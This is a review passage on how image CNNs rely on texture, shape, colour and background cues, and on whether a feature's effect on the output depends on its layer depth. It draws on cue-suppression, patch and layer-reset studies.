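Researchers can also test simple features by removing or replacing them in the image. A 2019 study by Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. CNNs usually named the object that supplied the texture, while people usually named the one that supplied the shape. This test shows which cue has more influence when the two conflict, but not how much the network's output depends on each cue in an ordinary photograph.

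Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting them into squares and shuffling the squares. A 3×3 grid (squares about 75 pixels wide) mainly disrupts overall shape, while a 6×6 grid (about 37 pixels) also breaks up local shape. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

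| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that training can greatly reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images generally relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. The shuffled squares have artificial edges, which could harm a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

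Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing. They measure the damage with handcrafted image descriptors rather than a neural network. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

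If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from a smooth distortion of shape, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations, replacing shuffling with distortion and using Gaussian blur, which damages edges more than Burgert's filter does. At one fixed pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. The two papers may therefore disagree as much because of the transformations as because of the matching.

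Texture and local shape both fit into a small part of the image, so either result is consistent with the good performance of BagNets. Colour, the simplest of these cues, mattered least in ordinary photographs. Removing it did less damage than blurring or distortion in all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested. This is compatible with the high average importance of simple features, because these also include lines and patterns, and other cues may compensate for missing colour. All these experiments change the image before the first layer, so they show that the output depends on a cue but not which layers carry it.

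### Backgrounds in agricultural photographs

A network can also use the background as a cue, without recognising the object. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, looked for channels that respond to visual properties of small, mostly background patches. They tested 48,013 pairings of a channel with a type of visual property and confirmed an association in 27.4%. The average confirmation rate fell from 40.2% in middle layers to 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest.

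The researchers did not change any channel, and they note that these associations do not show which features influence the network's decisions. They tested the best-performing descriptors, those for edges and certain oriented textures, only in the middle layers, which raises the rate there. The rate still fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%, for one family of texture descriptors that they tested at all three depths.

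An earlier study of the same kind of network, which Dalal and colleagues summarise, did intervene on the input. The researchers trained CNNs on whole photographs and tested them on enlarged 20×20-pixel patches from the corners and centre. On a dataset with nine classes of weed images, accuracy was 51% to 55%, against 11% for random guessing. On a dataset with 27 classes of plant disease, it was 2% to 7%, close to the chance level of 4%. Unequal class sizes explained part of the effect, since a network that always gives the most common answer can beat random guessing.

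The patch test shows that a small piece of background can be enough for a correct answer, but not that the network depends on the background when the plant is visible. It also doesn't show that early features are responsible, because every layer processes the enlarged patch. The associations were also poor predictors of how well networks did on patches. Among the five datasets that Dalal and colleagues analysed, the rate of confirmed associations was lowest for cassava, where networks did well on patches, and highest for sugarcane, where they did only moderately well.

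### Does position explain the size of an effect?

Harradon and colleagues found that the strongest concept effects grew with depth, and Melander and colleagues found that ablations worked better in later blocks. But a late unit has fewer layers after it that could dilute its effect, so its larger effect may reflect its position rather than a more meaningful feature.

If each layer multiplies a change by g, a change of 1 becomes g^10 after ten layers, which is about 0.11 if g is 0.8 and about 6.2 if g is 1.2. A late unit's position therefore gives it more influence on the output only if the layers shrink changes. *AG-REPA* (2026), a paper on audio models, points out that later layers can amplify, preserve or weaken an early change, so depth alone does not determine which layers are most sensitive.

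In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) proved that networks with sufficiently large random weights can amplify changes exponentially with the number of remaining layers. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the first layer's weights lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same amount in the fifth layer lowered it by barely 2. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, reduced the amplification. An early feature's large effect on the output can therefore also result from its position in the network.

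### Controls for position

*On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) scaled the noise in each layer of AlexNet to the standard deviation of that layer's weights, because equal noise would disturb a layer with much smaller weights more. Noise in earlier convolutional layers still did more damage than noise in later ones. The size of the noise relative to the weights therefore does not explain the difference, although amplification by later layers could.

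The same problem arises with activations. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shifted a language model's activations towards those of a clean run, by the same distance at each of six layers. The improvement in the answer's margin rose from 0.023 at layer 40 to 0.465 at layer 54, then fell to 0.417 at layer 56. The final fall shows that intervening closer to the output is not always more effective. But the overall rise remained even though the shifts were the same size, and closeness to the output could still partly explain it.

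Testing random changes can show how much dilution to expect. As a control, *Encoded Early, Used Late* replaced the change that represents a person's expertise with a random one of the same length. If both fade when inserted early, the later layers may weaken changes in general, but if only the expertise change fades, the explanation must involve what it represents.

Other researchers compare whole layers by undoing their training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) resets one layer to its weights from before training, leaves the others unchanged and measures performance again. It calls the layer critical if performance falls and ambient if performance hardly changes. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises the results, reporting that the later layers of common image classifiers tolerated this reset even though training had changed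 their weights considerably. *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance* (2022) also reports that trained early layers can work well with reset deeper ones, and describes the reason as an open problem. These results are evidence against the idea that layers generally become more important with depth. However, a reset layer still passes information on, so the test measures how much the network needs that layer's training rather than its activations.

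Comparing features within one layer avoids the problem of position most directly. Fel and colleagues did this in the penultimate layer. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, replaced selected channels with their means and compared the damage with that from replacing random channels in the same block. The selected channels responded to the same pattern at two sizes, apparently by adding a smaller version from the skip connection to a larger one from the convolutions. Longon chose random channels whose replacement did at least about as much damage on ordinary images. On enlarged images, replacing the selected channels did relatively more damage, and this effect was small but consistent. Position cannot explain the difference, because both groups of channels had the same layers after them.

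An early exit, a classifier attached to an intermediate layer, would help to test dilution. Researchers could remove an early feature and compare the effect on the early exit with the effect on the final output. A large effect at the exit and a small one at the end would mean later layers had diluted the feature's effect or compensated for its loss. *Should You Go Deeper?* used shortened networks that resemble early exits, but it trained them separately and compared their overall accuracy, not the effects of single features.
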